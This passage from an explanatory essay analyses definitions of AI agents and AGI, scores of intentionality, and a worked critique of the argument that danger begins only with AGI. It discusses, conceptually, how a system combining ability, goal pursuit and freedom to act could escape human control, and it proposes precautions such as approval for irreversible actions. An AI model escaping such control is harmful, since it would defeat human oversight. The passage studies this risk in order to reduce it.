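This choice makes sense for predicting what systems will do or deciding how closely to supervise them, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether switching a system off could wrong it. That person could add a separate rating based on the consciousness checklist of Butlin, Long and colleagues, although that rating would overlap with any score for goal pursuit.

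The closest thing to a mind score in *Defining AI Agents* is a test of "intentionality" by Chiappetta and Mahari (2026). They drew on American court cases and philosophical writing about intent, and they score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, persistence over time and coherence. A system gets 0 for purpose if it only reacts, and 4 if it forms lasting aims that carry over to new situations. The test uses mental terms, but every score depends on behaviour, so Searle could accept a perfect result and still reply that the system had only as-if intentionality.

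### Checking an argument step by step

Separate scores don't prevent a bad inference if people go on reasoning from one property to another without noticing. One can check an argument about AI in four steps:

1. Replace labels such as "AGI" with the definitions that the argument needs, and write down which property each line is about.
2. Find every place where the property changes.
3. State the bridging premise that would make the change valid.
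4. Ask what evidence supports that premise, and whether it holds for all systems, for most or only for some.

Here is an invented argument to try this on: "Today's AI is narrow, so it is a tool. AGI will be an agent. So the danger begins with AGI."

| Line | Property | Bridging premise needed |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI is narrow | Breadth | None, since this is a starting claim |
| So it is a tool | Goal pursuit | Every narrow system is a tool |
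| AGI will be an agent | From breadth to goal pursuit | Every system as broad as a person will pursue goals by acting |
| So the danger begins with AGI | Danger | No system is dangerous unless it is both an agent and as broad as a person |

The starting claim is out of date. Even ChatGPT-3.5 scored 3 out of 5 for breadth, and the leading models of 2026 can do far more. A defender could say that "narrow" means narrower than a well-educated person, which Hendrycks and colleagues found was true of the 2025 models. But that definition covers both chess programs and language models, so calling a system narrow gives very little information about how it works.

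The Waymo car is a counterexample to the premise that every narrow system is a tool. Even "most narrow systems are tools" is open to the same doubts as Karnofsky's generalisation from existing software. The conclusion is also false, since companies already use language models as agents.

If the definition of AGI includes autonomy, the claim that AGI will be an agent is close to true by definition. But the claim then doesn't cover broad systems that lack autonomy, and the argument gives no reason to think those systems are safe. If AGI only means human-level breadth, the claim is a forecast, which the spread of agents since 2023 supports for many general systems but not for all.

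The last line fails for a different reason, which is that "danger" could mean several things:

| Danger | What it requires | Does it begin with AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| A system escapes human control | Ability, goals and freedom to act, according to Bengio and colleagues | Not necessarily, because each comes in degrees |
| A system causes harm by malfunctioning | Control over something that matters | No: Knight Capital's faulty trading code was narrow |
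| A person uses a system to cause harm | Capability in a dangerous field | No: a tool that gives good advice on weapons could be enough |

Only the danger of losing control is plausibly linked to the combination of properties in the argument. Even for that danger, the word "begins" may mislead by suggesting a threshold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose we rate ability, goal pursuit and freedom to act from 0 to 1 and multiply the ratings to get a rough measure of the danger. Multiplying fits the claim that removing any one property removes the danger. A system with 0.8 on each gets about 0.51, and a system with 0.6 on each gets about 0.22. If people call only the 0.8 system AGI, they will overlook an earlier system with more than two fifths of the danger. If the owners of the 0.8 system cut its freedom to act to 0.2, the measure falls to about 0.13, although its ability and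 goal pursuit are unchanged.

The argument can be repaired as follows:

1. The more a system combines broad ability, goal pursuit and freedom to act, the greater the danger that people will lose control of it.
2. Some current systems already combine all three to some degree, and developers are increasing each of them.
3. So the danger of losing control is growing now, and need not wait for a system that everyone calls AGI.

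The repaired argument refers to the same combination of properties and the same kind of danger throughout, so it needs no hidden step. The spread of agents that work for long periods across many fields supports its second premise well. The first premise rests mostly on reasoning about what a system would need to escape control, because nobody has seen a highly capable system do so. More capable systems might also be better at following instructions, which would reduce the danger, so the first premise has to compare systems that are equally well behaved.

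This version still justifies more caution with general agents than with narrow tools, which was the sensible part of the original. It also supports precautions that developers can take before anyone announces AGI, such as requiring approval for irreversible actions or training a system only on the field in which it will work. It does not justify ignoring accidents with narrow agents or the misuse of tools, which need separate arguments. Since nobody knows how steeply the danger rises with each property, two people could accept the whole argument and still disagree about whether to stop building general agents or only supervise them.
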